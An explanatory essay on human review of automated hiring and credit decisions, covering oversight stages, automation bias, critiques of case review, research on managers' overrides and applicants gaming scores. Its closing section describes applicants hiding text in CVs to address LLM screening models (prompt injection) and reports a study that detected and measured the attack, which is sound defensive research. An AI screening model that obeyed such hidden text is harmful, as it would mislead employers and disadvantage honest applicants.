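# Human oversight of automated corporate decisions and the incentives it is meant to check

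## How companies automate decisions and where a person can review them

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or produces a score or recommendation that largely determines it. Companies use these systems to decide whom to interview, hire or lend to, and what interest rate to charge. Some systems use no artificial intelligence and apply a fixed rule, such as rejecting everyone without a driving licence, while others run a statistical model trained on thousands of past cases. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, counts both kinds as automated decision systems in its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

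The usual proposal for keeping automated decision systems in check is to have a person review the software's output, with the power to change it. How much the reviewer can see and change depends on the stage at which the review happens, so it helps to follow one job application and one loan application from start to finish.

### A job application

Large employers receive far more applications than they can read. In its *Key findings* on automated recruitment, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes a company that gets around 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate posts.

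The applicant fills in a form and uploads a CV. Many forms open with yes-or-no questions, known in recruitment as "kill questions", about the right to work in the country or a qualification the job requires. A wrong answer ends the application. The ICO treats this as enforcing a static rule, not as making a decision about the person. People use judgement when they choose the questions, but nobody looks at the individual answers.

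Software then parses the CV, sorting the text into fields such as employers, dates, degrees and skills, and filters run over those fields. Fuller, Raman and colleagues surveyed more than 2,250 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany for *Hidden Workers*, a 2021 report from Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture. They found that 48% of employers filtered candidates for middle-skill jobs on whether the CV showed an employment gap of more than six months. The filter has no access to the reason for the gap, which may be a difficult pregnancy or a spouse's military posting. If it rejects the application outright, no recruiter opens the file. The software ranks the remaining applications on criteria such as years of experience and keywords.

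Many employers add a scored test. The best-documented example comes from the vendor pymetrics. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records from 2018 to 2022, which covered about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games, which the software used to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 people who already held the job from random profiles in its database. The model scored every applicant from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the cut-off between "do not recommend" and "recommend". On average, it recommended 58.2% of a position's applicants. The employer influenced the result mainly by choosing which current employees to use as examples, which it did before anyone applied. Pymetrics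 stored each applicant's gameplay and reused it for any other pymetrics position the person applied to within 330 days.

A recruiter becomes involved only at this point, usually through a dashboard that shows scores, ranks or colours, with the applicant's answers a click away. A pymetrics position drew 2,404 applications on average, so a recruiter who spent two minutes on each would need about 80 hours to read them all. Bommasani and colleagues considered full manual review infeasible at that volume and treated "do not recommend" as a rejection, although they could not observe what hiring managers did with the recommendations. The regulator, the ICO, similarly tells applicants in *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) that an application scoring below a set threshold may fail before a recruiter can review it. Applicants who pass go on to an interview,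 and for many of them the interviewer is the first person to consider them at any length. Some employers also use software to score the interview transcript.

### A loan application

A loan application starts when the applicant, or a loan officer or broker acting for them, types in income, employer, existing debts and the sum wanted. The lender's software adds a credit file from a credit bureau, which collects records of how people have repaid earlier debts. Somebody may check the stated income against payslips or tax records, or the lender may accept it as entered. A loan officer or broker who types in the figures is often the only person in the process who has spoken to the applicant.

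A model then estimates the probability that the borrower will fail to repay, using the records of past borrowers with similar recorded details. It usually converts this probability to a score, with higher scores meaning lower risk. The software also calculates ratios such as monthly debt payments to monthly income. People at the lender can look at these numbers, though a loan officer rarely knows how the model produced the score.

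Next, the company chooses a cut-off, which is a business decision. Suppose a lender earns £500 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses £4,500 on one that goes bad. If the probability of default is *p*, the loan is profitable on average when (1 − *p*) × 500 is greater than *p* × 4,500, or when *p* is below 10%. The lender then approves an applicant whom the model puts at 9.9% and declines one at 10.1%, though no model can reliably tell those two people apart. A small change in stated income can move an applicant across the cut-off. For this reason, many lenders automatically approve applicants above one score, decline those below another, and send those in between to an underwriter, an employee who reads the file and decides.

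The score usually determines the interest rate as well. Lenders charge more in lower score bands, so a borrower who only just clears the cut-off pays more interest over the life of the loan. At some lenders, a loan officer may adjust the rate within limits. The lender then keeps the loan or sells it to an investor, often bundled with many others. Investors never meet the borrowers. They receive a table of scores, incomes and ratios, and can have a sample of files checked, but only after the loans have been paid out.

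### How common automated screening is

The most commonly quoted figure, that 90% of employers screen applicants automatically, is weakly supported. Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, an interview with the pymetrics researchers for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, attributes it to the World Economic Forum. The Forum's article *Hiring with AI doesn't have to be so inhumane* (2025) includes the figure but cites no source. The article also promotes an AI interviewer made by the company micro1 and carries a note that the views are the author's alone. Bommasani and colleagues repeat the figure for US employers.

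This claim probably comes from the 2021 survey by Fuller and colleagues, which reports in almost the same words that more than 90% of employers used their recruitment management system to filter or rank candidates. But only 63% of the employers surveyed said they had such a system (75% in the United States, 58% in the United Kingdom, 54% in Germany), so the 90% seems to refer only to those employers. If so, about 59% of all surveyed employers filtered or ranked candidates this way. The survey is also several years old, and it counts simple filters, such as one that screens out candidates without a degree, as well as machine-learning models.

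More recent figures are narrower in scope. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* cites a survey of 1,000 UK human-resources and recruitment professionals, in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely. Zinc, a background-checking firm that sells to that market, ran the survey. The ICO itself contacted 37 employers in 2025 and concluded that 16 of them were probably letting software make decisions about candidates, according to its *Introduction* to the findings. It chose those employers because they appeared to use the tools, so the result can't be generalised to all employers. There is even less recent evidence on lending. The EDPS lists credit approval among the decisions for which organisations increasingly rely on automation, but doesn't give the share of lenders that do so.

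### Where a person can look

In the strictest arrangement, a person must approve each outcome, or can change it, before it takes effect. Engineers and lawyers call this a human in the loop. An override is a decision by the reviewer that departs from the system's recommendation. The EDPS considers oversight while a system is running potentially the most consequential kind, because the reviewer can still intervene before anyone is harmed.

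Reviewing every case costs money, and many companies review only flagged ones, such as those in the lender's middle band. How well this works depends on the flagging. In an example from the EDPS, a well-designed system would pass a welfare claim to an official if the income on record conflicted with the income declared. The EDPS also warns that a system may register high uncertainty but have no way to hand the case to a person. A score that is wrong but far from the cut-off raises no flag, so nobody reviews it.

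An appeal comes after the decision and depends on the rejected person knowing there is something to contest. The ICO found that many employers had ordinary procedures for challenging a hiring decision, which it thought were a good basis to build on. But the privacy notices it read mostly described the tools in general terms or pointed to a third party's policy. An appeal can also succeed too late, after the employer has filled the job.

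All three are forms of case review, which examines one decision at a time. System-level oversight examines how a system behaves over many decisions, through audits, monitoring and control of what the system is built to predict. Some faults only show up at this level. The standard example is adverse impact, a markedly lower pass rate for one protected group, which a recruiter reading one rejected application could not notice. US practice often flags a pass rate below four-fifths of the highest group's. Across all the pymetrics applications, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes this test. However, US guidelines apply the test job by job, and Bommasani and colleagues found individual positions that failed it.

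Case review also misses wrongful rejections that only system-level work can detect. A company never sees whether a rejected applicant would have done the job well or a declined borrower would have repaid, so these errors leave almost no trace in its records. In Smith's interview, Sarah Bana, one of the pymetrics researchers, suggests letting a random subset of applicants through the first stage regardless of score and seeing how they fare. The same experiment is harder to ask of a lender, because it would have to make some loans that its own model predicts will lose money.

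### Why a reviewer may review nothing

Most of the employers who spoke to the ICO believed that their software only supported decisions, since hiring managers looked at the scores and picked candidates by hand. The regulator concluded that in practice many of them were relying on automated decisions, a finding it puts at the head of its *Recruitment rewired*, the report on the whole exercise. (The evidence came from voluntary conversations and documents; the ICO did not audit anyone.)

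In one of the ICO's case studies, a manager sees each candidate's overall score as red, amber or green, and can open the candidate's answers. The manager has been trained to review everyone but, with a long list and little time, reads the greens, looks at some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. A person clicks to make every rejection, but for the red candidates that person adds no judgement beyond the score. So within one hiring round, a successful candidate may get real consideration while an unsuccessful one, who most needed a check, gets none. The ICO also rejects the argument that managers or psychologists who helped to design the scoring have reviewed its results, since they did that work long before any particular applicant applied.

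Shortage of time explains only part of this. Reviewers who have plenty of time can still be affected by automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output, particularly when the software works on data they feel unqualified to judge. They may also lack the authority to disagree, or fear the consequences of overriding a system that turns out to be right. The EDPS argues that when people accept an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated, whatever their formal roles. It recommends that companies whose staff lean heavily on a system's recommendations treat the system as if it were running on its own. Whether a reviewer's involvement is "meaningful" also has legal consequences in the UK.

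### Who gains what

Each party to these decisions wants something slightly different from the score, and each has its own means of affecting it.

| Party | What it gains | What it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | An interview, a loan, a lower interest rate | The CV, the test answers, the stated income |
| Recruiter or loan officer | Filled vacancies or closed loans, sometimes a commission; less work per case | What goes into the file, which cases get attention |
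| Software vendor | Licence fees and renewals | The model, the suggested cut-off, the test results it publishes |
| Company | Cheaper and faster decisions | The system's objective, the cut-off, how it pays staff |
| Investor who buys the loans | The borrowers' repayments with interest | The price it offers and the checks it demands |

A company wants good employees and borrowers who repay, but from week to week it sees only cost and speed. Fuller and colleagues concluded that recruiting systems do what they were built to do, minimise the time and money recruiters spend, and recommended judging recruitment by how soon new employees become productive and how long they stay. A company in the UK also has a reason to overstate how much its reviewers do, because the extra safeguards for automated decisions do not apply to a process with meaningful human involvement. When a lender approves a loan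 and then sells it, the buyer bears the loss if the borrower defaults.

Three kinds of failure grow out of these interests.

- A gamed input is information that somebody has changed to obtain a better score without a matching change in what the score should measure. Example: an applicant copies the skills listed in the job advertisement into a CV without having them.
- An unintended incentive is a reward, created by a score or a pay scheme, for behaviour that its designers did not want. Example: a commission on every closed loan gives a loan officer a reason to round the applicant's income up.
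- A proxy objective is the measurable quantity that a system predicts or maximises in place of what the company really wants, and it is misaligned where the two come apart. Example: the pymetrics models learned to pick out people who played the games like current employees, when the employer wanted people who would do the job well.

A single loan file can involve both an unintended incentive and a gamed input. The loan officer's commission creates an incentive to round up the applicant's income, and an underwriter who sees only the finished file has no obvious sign of the commission or the rounding.

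## Three views of what human review is worth

Researchers and regulators disagree about how much an underwriter or a recruiter adds by checking a system's output. Some think a person should look at every decision with serious consequences, because people can learn things about an applicant that the data leave out. Others think reviewing individual cases mostly gives false comfort, and that the hard questions should be asked earlier, when an institution decides whether to use the system. Economists tracked how long workers stayed after managers had overruled a hiring test, and concluded that the managers' discretion often made hiring worse.

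They also differ over whether review is meant to make predictions more accurate, treat people more fairly or give them a way to object. A reviewer may treat a lender's applicants more fairly while making its predictions slightly less accurate, and improving the predictions may not help an applicant who wants to object.

### A person should look at each case

Correct data can still mislead. Suppose a couple normally bring home €5,000 a month and want a mortgage that costs €1,400, or 28% of their income. While one of them is on parental leave, they bring home €3,200, and the same payment is 44% of their income. Software with a 40% limit will decline them. A person could find out with one question that their income will recover in a few months.

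*The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), from the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin, describes a similar case from interviews with people who work in German lending. René Stephan, a customer adviser, recalls a mortgage application from parents on leave. He would never have expected the bank to offer them a mortgage, but a caseworker he consulted thought their situation was understandable and told him to process the application by hand.

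Banks often use a traffic-light version of the three score bands, with a risk analyst deciding the yellow cases in the middle. Front-desk staff can see the scores but cannot change a clear result. They advise applicants, help them avoid mistakes on the form and pass unclear cases on. Because several people each do part of the job, HIIG rejects the idea of a single overseer watching a machine. It also reports that most of the software still applies fixed if-then rules and adaptive AI is not yet common in credit checks. This probably makes the analysts more valuable than they would be beside a better model, because a fixed rule cannot account for circumstances it has no field for.

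Supporters of case review also make an argument about justice, which Green (2022), one of their main critics, states well in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He distinguishes rules, which fix the consequences of a fact in advance, from standards, which leave someone to judge how a general aim applies to a particular person. "Decline if payments exceed 40% of income" is a rule, while "lend to people who can reasonably be expected to repay" is a standard. Rules make decisions consistent and predictable, but software applies them even where the decision calls for a standard. Green accepts that doing justice to an individual requires human judgement when a decision involves ethics and context. He also cites research in which people found algorithmic decisions less trustworthy and less fair than human ones, and found it dehumanising to be evaluated by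 an algorithm.

A rejected applicant may also want to respond to the decision. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, describes a long-standing theory that applicants judge a selection procedure by whether it relates to the job, gives them a chance to perform, treats people consistently and respectfully, and comes with an explanation. An applicant whose CV the software has misread needs somebody who can listen to the correction and act on it. That person can also give reasons and answer for them, which software cannot.

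The EDPS supports human oversight if it meets four conditions, which draw on work by Sterz and colleagues. The reviewer needs a means of intervening, the information to evaluate the decision, the freedom to depart from the system's output, and what the EDPS calls "fitting intentions", meaning a real commitment to reducing the risk to the people affected. Poland's public employment service shows how a reviewer can have the formal power to intervene but little support or freedom to use it. Between 2014 and 2019, the service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

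These same sources support much of the critics' reply. HIIG found that some bank employees didn't know whether their system used AI or fixed rules, that nobody had an overview of the whole process, and that prejudice against certain ways of living could affect a decision. Its interviews show that staff make exceptions and value the power to do so, but they can't show whether those exceptions turn out well. That would require comparing how the borrowers repaid. The parents on leave were also lucky to have a curious adviser. An applicant in the same position with a red score and a less curious adviser would have had no review. The EDPS itself concludes that reviewers cannot repair an inherently flawed system, and that institutions should also evaluate systems before using them.

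### Oversight should move from reviewers to institutions

Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, took that last point much further. He collected 41 policy documents from around the world that said something about how people should oversee algorithms in the public sector. Of these, 23 were proposed or enacted laws, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned American risk scores used in criminal justice and child welfare. By human oversight he means a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a specific prediction, which is case review. He sorted the documents by what they asked for:

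- 20 restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means;
- 14 insisted that a human must keep discretion over the decision;
- seven required human involvement to be "meaningful".

He first argues that research does not support the expectation behind any of these. A restriction on solely automated decisions covers few cases because most important public decisions already involve a person. An agency can also avoid the restriction by adding someone who approves everything. Many of these laws let people request human review after a decision, but this puts the burden on someone the decision has already harmed.

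Green argues that giving people discretion works little better, because they are bad at telling when an algorithm is wrong. Some defer too much, as when London police checked matches from a live facial recognition system and judged three times as many to be correct as actually were. Others depart from good advice. In several parts of the United States, judges have often overruled recommendations to release defendants before trial, and have treated Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with the same risk score.

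None of the documents defined "meaningful" review. They suggested that reviewers should understand the algorithm and weigh all the relevant information, but Green cites experiments in which explanations increased people's trust in wrong recommendations. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Even reviewers who don't simply defer to the software may start to give more weight to what it measures. In simulated court decisions, judges, law students and laypeople who saw a risk score gave more weight to risk relative to other considerations.

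In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a difficulty that underlies these findings. An organisation automates a task because the machine does it better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that the machine is doing it well. Green argues that judging a prediction's quality is harder than making one, so the reviewer ends up with a harder job than before.

Green's second criticism is about what happens when people believe in the safeguard anyway. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular. If the score can't change a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it can, the court needs to know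 whether it is good enough. Similarly, a company that would not trust a hiring model to reject applicants on its own needs evidence that the recruiter reviewing its decisions catches the mistakes.

Trust in the reviewer also changes who takes the blame. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls the nearest human operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In her account, which the EDPS quotes, the operator absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the technological system. Green gives a case from Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. All three companies behind the technology blamed the way officers had investigated. So did the police chief, who had himself admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and his department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer.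 The officers could have investigated properly, but they had not made the decision to buy the system.

Something similar could easily happen in a company. The ICO described a hiring manager who glances at the candidates marked red and rejects them. If those rejections proved discriminatory, the employer could point out that a trained manager made each one, even though the employer set the manager's workload and chose the score. Supporters of case review want someone to hold responsible, but if Elish is right, that person will often have very little control.

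Green would put the burden on institutions instead. In the first stage of his proposal, an agency that wants to use an algorithm writes a public justification. It must show that the use doesn't cross a "red line", such as a violation of fundamental rights, that would make even an accurate system unacceptable. It then considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, judged by rigorous tests, openness about how it works and the harm an error would do. The answers settle the starting point:

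| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people decide; the algorithm helps only where rigorous research shows a benefit | Only people decide |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | Mainly or only people decide; the algorithm helps only where rigorous research shows a benefit |

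If the agency wants people and software to work together, it has to test the combination as well as the software. Green suggests starting with laboratory experiments on laypeople, which are quick and cheap, and then running experiments with the staff who will use the system. After launch the agency should keep monitoring, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities. In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the justification, and the agency may use the algorithm only if they approve. This is system-level oversight, but it starts before there are any decisions to audit.

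Green wrote about governments, though he notes that some of his documents also cover other organisations and that much of his analysis applies to them. His evidence on reviewers applies most readily to companies, because there is no reason to think company employees are better at spotting a machine's errors. Companies also face the same temptation to use the reviewer to deflect criticism. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, then described it as only a "second opinion" when critics objected. A software vendor could make both claims just as easily.

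The second stage is hard to apply to companies. No electorate votes on a lender's scoring model, and a private employer does not owe applicants everything that a state owes its citizens. Green also wants agencies to disclose source code and training data, but a company that did so would reveal commercial secrets and could help applicants game its scores. A regulator or an outside auditor could instead inspect the system in confidence, and the EDPS suggests involving workers' representatives in the design of hiring systems. The first stage needs less adaptation. An employer could write down why it wants a model, test it with its own recruiters, and drop it if the recruiters don't catch its errors.

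There are good replies to Green, some of which he anticipates. He says the limit of what better-designed review could achieve is an open empirical question. For example, people do better with an algorithm's advice if they first have to record a preliminary decision of their own. He also mentions an evaluation of the child welfare score in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. The value of a finding that reviewers make predictions worse also depends on what is being predicted. If researchers score a loan officer solely on forecasting default, it will look like a mistake when the officer gives weight to some other legitimate consideration.

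A test before launch also measures how a system performs across many people, so it may pass a system that fails the couple on parental leave. Green does not want to remove people from decisions, and he would leave some kinds entirely to them. He wants institutions to presume that case review doesn't work until they have evidence that it does. In a company, though, the people who gather that evidence may be the same people who chose the software.

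### Companies should restrict overrides

When a manager hires someone with a poor test score, the employer cannot tell from the decision alone whether the manager knew something the test missed or was just wrong. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) therefore looked at what happened to the people hired. An anonymous vendor gave them records from 15 firms that used its job test to fill the same type of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants answered an online questionnaire about their technical skills, personality, reasoning and responses to work situations. The vendor's algorithm rated 48% of them green, 32% yellow and 20% red. The firms encouraged their HR managers to use these ratings but let them hire whomever they preferred.

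The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, so the economists could compare workers hired with and without it while allowing for differences between places and periods. In the 2017 version of the paper, which covers nearly 266,000 hires, testing increased how long workers stayed by just over 25% and their chance of staying for a year by 7.5 percentage points.

To interpret the managers' exceptions, Hoffman and colleagues used a simple model. A manager's satisfaction with hiring a particular worker is

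*U* = (1 − *k*)*a* + *kb*

where *a* is the worker's value to the firm and *b* is anything else that attracts the manager, such as a shared hobby or a misplaced confidence in having read the candidate well. The number *k*, between 0 and 1, measures how much *b* counts. The manager also has some private information about *a*, perhaps from an interview. When *k* is zero, a manager overrules the test only if that information favours the lower-scoring applicant, so managers who make more exceptions should end up with better workers. A higher *k* produces exceptions that do the firm no good. If the managers who make the most exceptions have the worst results, some of those exceptions must come from bias or error, even if others rest on real knowledge.

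An exception occurs each time a manager hires someone while passing over an applicant with a better colour rating. The exception rate is the number of exceptions divided by the highest number possible in that group of applicants. For example, if three greens and two yellows apply for two jobs and the manager hires one of each, the yellow has been hired ahead of two greens, which makes two exceptions. Hiring both yellows would have made six, so the exception rate is one third. The average rate in the data was 22%, and some managers' rates were consistently well above others'.

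Hoffman and colleagues compared managers at the same location with similar applicants and found that job tenure was 6% to 7% shorter when a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher. They estimate that a firm staffed by managers at the 10th percentile of exception rates would keep its workers about 15% longer than one staffed by managers at the 90th. The test's benefit was 0.23 log points at locations with the average exception rate, and each additional standard deviation of exceptions reduced it by 0.14 log points, more than half of that benefit.

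The sharpest comparison involves applicants whom a manager passed over and then hired in a later month. Greens who had to wait stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and yellows who had to wait stayed about 12% longer than the reds hired ahead of them. If the managers had good reasons for their exceptions, the people they chose first should have stayed longer instead. The gap between greens and yellows was only 4%, which is too imprecise to mean much.

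How far a company should rely on this depends partly on whether tenure is a good measure of a worker. Tenure mattered to these firms because half the workers left within 99 days and the first several weeks were paid training. But people also stay in a job because they have no better offer, and the vendor advertised its test as a way to reduce turnover, so tenure was a favorable measure for the test. Hoffman and colleagues checked whether managers were giving up tenure to get faster workers. They had data on output per hour for about 62,000 workers at six firms and found no sign that exceptions raised it much. The estimates were noisy, and they don't show that exceptions lowered output either.

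No one ran an experiment in which some managers lost their discretion, either. The records also omit job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had turned the job down would wrongly appear to have made an exception. The result held when the economists looked only at groups with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this error is less likely. They caution that the workers did simple tasks alone and that the HR managers generally didn't supervise them afterwards. Judgement may be more valuable in complex jobs, and they cite research in which expert reviewers of scientific proposals supplied useful information missing from CVs and other measurable data.

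Every exception in this study gave a job to someone with a worse colour rating than somebody the manager turned down. A firm that banned exceptions might keep its workers longer, but an applicant whom the test rated red by mistake would lose what may be their only chance of being hired. Hoffman and colleagues also suggest milder options, such as restricting the managers who make the most exceptions, telling managers how their hires turned out, or tying pay more closely to results.

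*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a newer experiment in which AI conducted some job interviews but people made every hiring decision, so it does not add support for taking people out of those decisions. Jabarian and Henkel worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company that was filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. A human recruiter then reviewed each applicant's interview and standardised test and decided whether to make an offer. The University of Chicago's business school summarised the experiment under the title *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* and called it an evaluation of "machine screening", although the AI did not screen anyone.

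Recruiters offered jobs to 9.73% of the applicants assigned to the AI and 8.70% of those assigned to a person, a relative increase of 12%. Among all applicants, those in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start work and 17% more likely to still be employed after a month. The company's recruiters had predicted the opposite. When applicants had a choice, 78% picked the AI. However, 5% of the AI's interviews ended because the applicant didn't want to talk to a machine, and 7% had technical problems.

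Jabarian and Henkel found that the AI covered more topics on average and drew out more of the information that recruiters use. In their revised paper (2026), they attribute this to consistency, because recruiters each conduct the same interview a little differently. They also report no fall in the productivity of the people hired. The experiment therefore supports standardising how a company collects information while people keep the decision. It does not show what would happen if recruiters could no longer overrule a score.

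The study's design also complicates the comparison, because recruiters assessed human-led interviews they had conducted themselves but AI-led interviews of people they had not met. They gave the AI-led interviews higher scores, but when making offers they put less weight on those scores and more on the language test. Some of the difference in results could come from having someone other than the interviewer assess candidates, which a company could do without AI. The paper discloses that Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the study ended.

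### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to four questions, and the answers may differ between a bank and a call centre.

**Can reviewers detect gaming?** Supporters of case review expect a person to notice inconsistencies in an applicant's story and ask follow-up questions. That seems plausible for a front-desk adviser who meets the borrower, but much less so for an analyst who receives only the file. Someone who would restrict overrides could add that a manager with discretion gives applicants another person to try to influence, and that an applicant with a low test score can sometimes succeed through charm. None of the research described so far set out to test reviewers with falsified applications.

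**Whose incentives do reviewers share?** In the model used by Hoffman and colleagues, the ideal manager has a *k* of zero and wants exactly what the firm wants. The "fitting intentions" that the EDPS asks for also include concern for the applicant, even when that disadvantages the employer. Pressure from above can defeat such intentions. Between 2016 and 2019, under the Robodebt scheme, Australia's welfare agency issued automated debt notices that its staff were supposed to check. Performance targets favoured the number of notices over their accuracy, and many employees processed them without proper review. The EDPS also cites a European Commission experiment in which professionals tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A company that aligns its reviewers with its own interests may therefore leave applicants with no one to protect theirs.

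A reviewer who reads one application at a time sees a score and has little reason to ask whether the system predicts the right thing. Green would have the institution check before launch that it can measure the outcome it cares about with reasonable accuracy. Restricting overrides is riskiest when the system predicts the wrong thing. If a hiring test favors applicants who are likely to stay but the employer needs skill, managers who keep overriding the test may be right, and their exceptions are a useful warning. An employer could learn from overrides by recording them and following up the results, but not if it forbids them.

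**Can a company afford review at scale?** Case review costs money for every applicant, and automating one stage can make the next more expensive. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, recruiters in the Philippine experiment took about twice as long to review the AI's interview notes as they did for human-led interviews. Lenders save money by sending analysts only the middle, or yellow, band of applications, but the cost still adds up. If 20% of 10,000 monthly applications are yellow and each takes half an hour, the analysts need 1,000 hours a month. Testing a system before launch is mostly a fixed cost, which a large lender can spread over far more decisions than a small employer can. Reviewing a sample is cheaper, but the EDPS points out that this happens after the decisions have taken effect, and that errors in cases outside the sample may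 go unnoticed.

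## Applicants who game the score

Whether an applicant games a score depends on how much acceptance is worth to them and how much it costs to change the information behind the score. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe this trade-off as a game between two players. The company moves first and publishes a rule for accepting and rejecting applications. An applicant whose true features are *x* then submits the features *x′* that maximise

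*V* · *f*(*x′*) − *c*(*x*, *x′*)

where *f* is 1 if the rule accepts the application and 0 if it doesn't, *V* is the value of acceptance, and *c* is the cost of changing *x* to *x′*. An applicant who would pass anyway changes nothing. Anyone else looks for the cheapest change that would get them accepted, and makes it only if it costs less than *V*. The company does well if its decisions on the altered applications match the ones it would have made on the true ones. Because it moves first, it can choose its rule with the applicants' response in mind, as long as it has a reasonable idea of their costs.

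The paper uses school admissions as its example. Children from homes with many books tend to do better at school, so a school might be tempted to count books when it selects pupils. Parents could then fill an attic with books that nobody reads. They would not be lying, and Hardt and colleagues use "gaming" only for conduct that is neither dishonest nor against the rules. The same formula also fits a CV with an invented degree if the cost includes the risk of exposure. A reviewer could expose the invented degree by phoning the university, but a visit to the attic would only confirm that the books are there.

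### A lender with a cut-off of 600

Suppose that everyone with an honest score of 600 or more deserves a loan and nobody else does, so the lender sets its cut-off at 600. Acceptance is worth €100 to each applicant, and every 10 extra points cost €20. An applicant whose honest score is 570 spends €60 to reach 600 and comes out €40 ahead. An applicant at 550 would have to spend the full €100 and would gain nothing, so gaming pays only above 550. The lender therefore accepts almost everyone whose honest score is above 550.

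The lender could respond by raising the cut-off to 650. An applicant at 590 would then have to spend €120 to reach it and would give up, as would everyone else below 600. Apart from people at exactly 600, who would only break even, the lender would again accept the borrowers it wanted. But honest applicants between 600 and 649 would have to pay to qualify for a loan they already deserved, €80 at a score of 610 and €20 at 640. Those who refuse to inflate their score, or don't realise that others are doing it, would get no loan.

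If a reviewer verifies enough of the inputs to double the cost of faking, to €40 for 10 points, the same €100 buys only 25 points. With a cut-off of 600, the range of scores from which applicants can fake their way to approval then shrinks by half, to scores above 575. The lender could also screen out undeserving applicants with a cut-off of 625 instead of 650, which spares honest applicants between 625 and 649 any expense. But if it leaves the cut-off at 650, honest applicants from 600 to 625 can no longer afford to reach it, and the lender loses good customers as a result of better checking.

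A model that ignores how applicants respond to it can become almost useless. In a computer experiment that reproduced Hardt and colleagues' set-up, *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) reports that such a model's accuracy fell from 81% to about 54% once people could respond, when guessing would have scored 50%. A model that correctly anticipated the response reached about 80%. These figures assume that people respond in their own best interest, but real applicants have less complete information, and some would consider it wrong to game the score.

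### Hidden text in CVs

Some applicants add text to their CVs that human readers can't see but screening software processes. A few use this hidden text to address the screening model directly, which security researchers call prompt injection.

Estimates of how many applicants try to trick AI screening differ by a factor of ten. ManpowerGroup, the largest staffing firm in the United States, detects hidden text in around 100,000 CVs a year, roughly 10% of those it scans with AI. Greenhouse, which runs a hiring platform, estimates that 1% of the CVs it reviewed in the first half of 2025 contained a trick. Both figures come from a New York Times article, republished by The Star as *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it*, which doesn't explain the gap or describe either firm's method.

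Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), a team from Duke University and elsewhere, provide a better measurement in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*. They examined 196,682 CVs from the recruitment software company hireEZ, with names and contact details removed. Of these, 83,277 came from a tool that matches applicants to jobs and covered July 2024 to November 2025. The other 113,405 came from employers' applicant databases and went back to 2019.

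The team built two detectors. One applies rules to find text that a reader would not notice, then has a language model judge whether it is an attempt to influence the screening or a harmless leftover. The other uses an AI model to compare an image of each page with the text that a computer extracts from the file. The researchers ran both on 62,029 CVs and checked samples by hand:

| Result | CVs | Checked by hand | Deliberate hidden text |
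|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged by the rules-based detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Flagged by the page comparison only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Flagged by neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

From this they estimated that 86.1% of the rules-based detector's flags were correct, compared with 92.7% of the flags from the page comparison. They used the rules-based detector for the full count because it was much faster and cost about a hundredth of a cent per CV. It flagged 2,030 CVs, or about 1%.

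Zhang and colleagues call this a lower bound because the detector may have missed some cases. However, it probably also includes about 280 false alarms, if 86.1% of the flags were correct. A check of 100 unflagged CVs found no hidden text, but a sample that small can't rule out hidden text in up to about 3% of all unflagged CVs, which would bring the overall rate to around 4%. The true rate on this platform could therefore be several times the headline figure, but it is very unlikely to be 10%.

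That helps a little in interpreting the two companies' figures. ManpowerGroup counts hidden text while Greenhouse counts tricks, but a broader definition at ManpowerGroup doesn't explain the gap. Zhang and colleagues counted hidden qualifications as well as hidden instructions and still found only 1%. Including harmless leftovers wouldn't close the gap either, because the rules flagged only about 2% of CVs before the language model sorted them. ManpowerGroup may instead attract different applicants, use a more sensitive detector, or scan an atypical selection of CVs. The 1% figure is much better supported.

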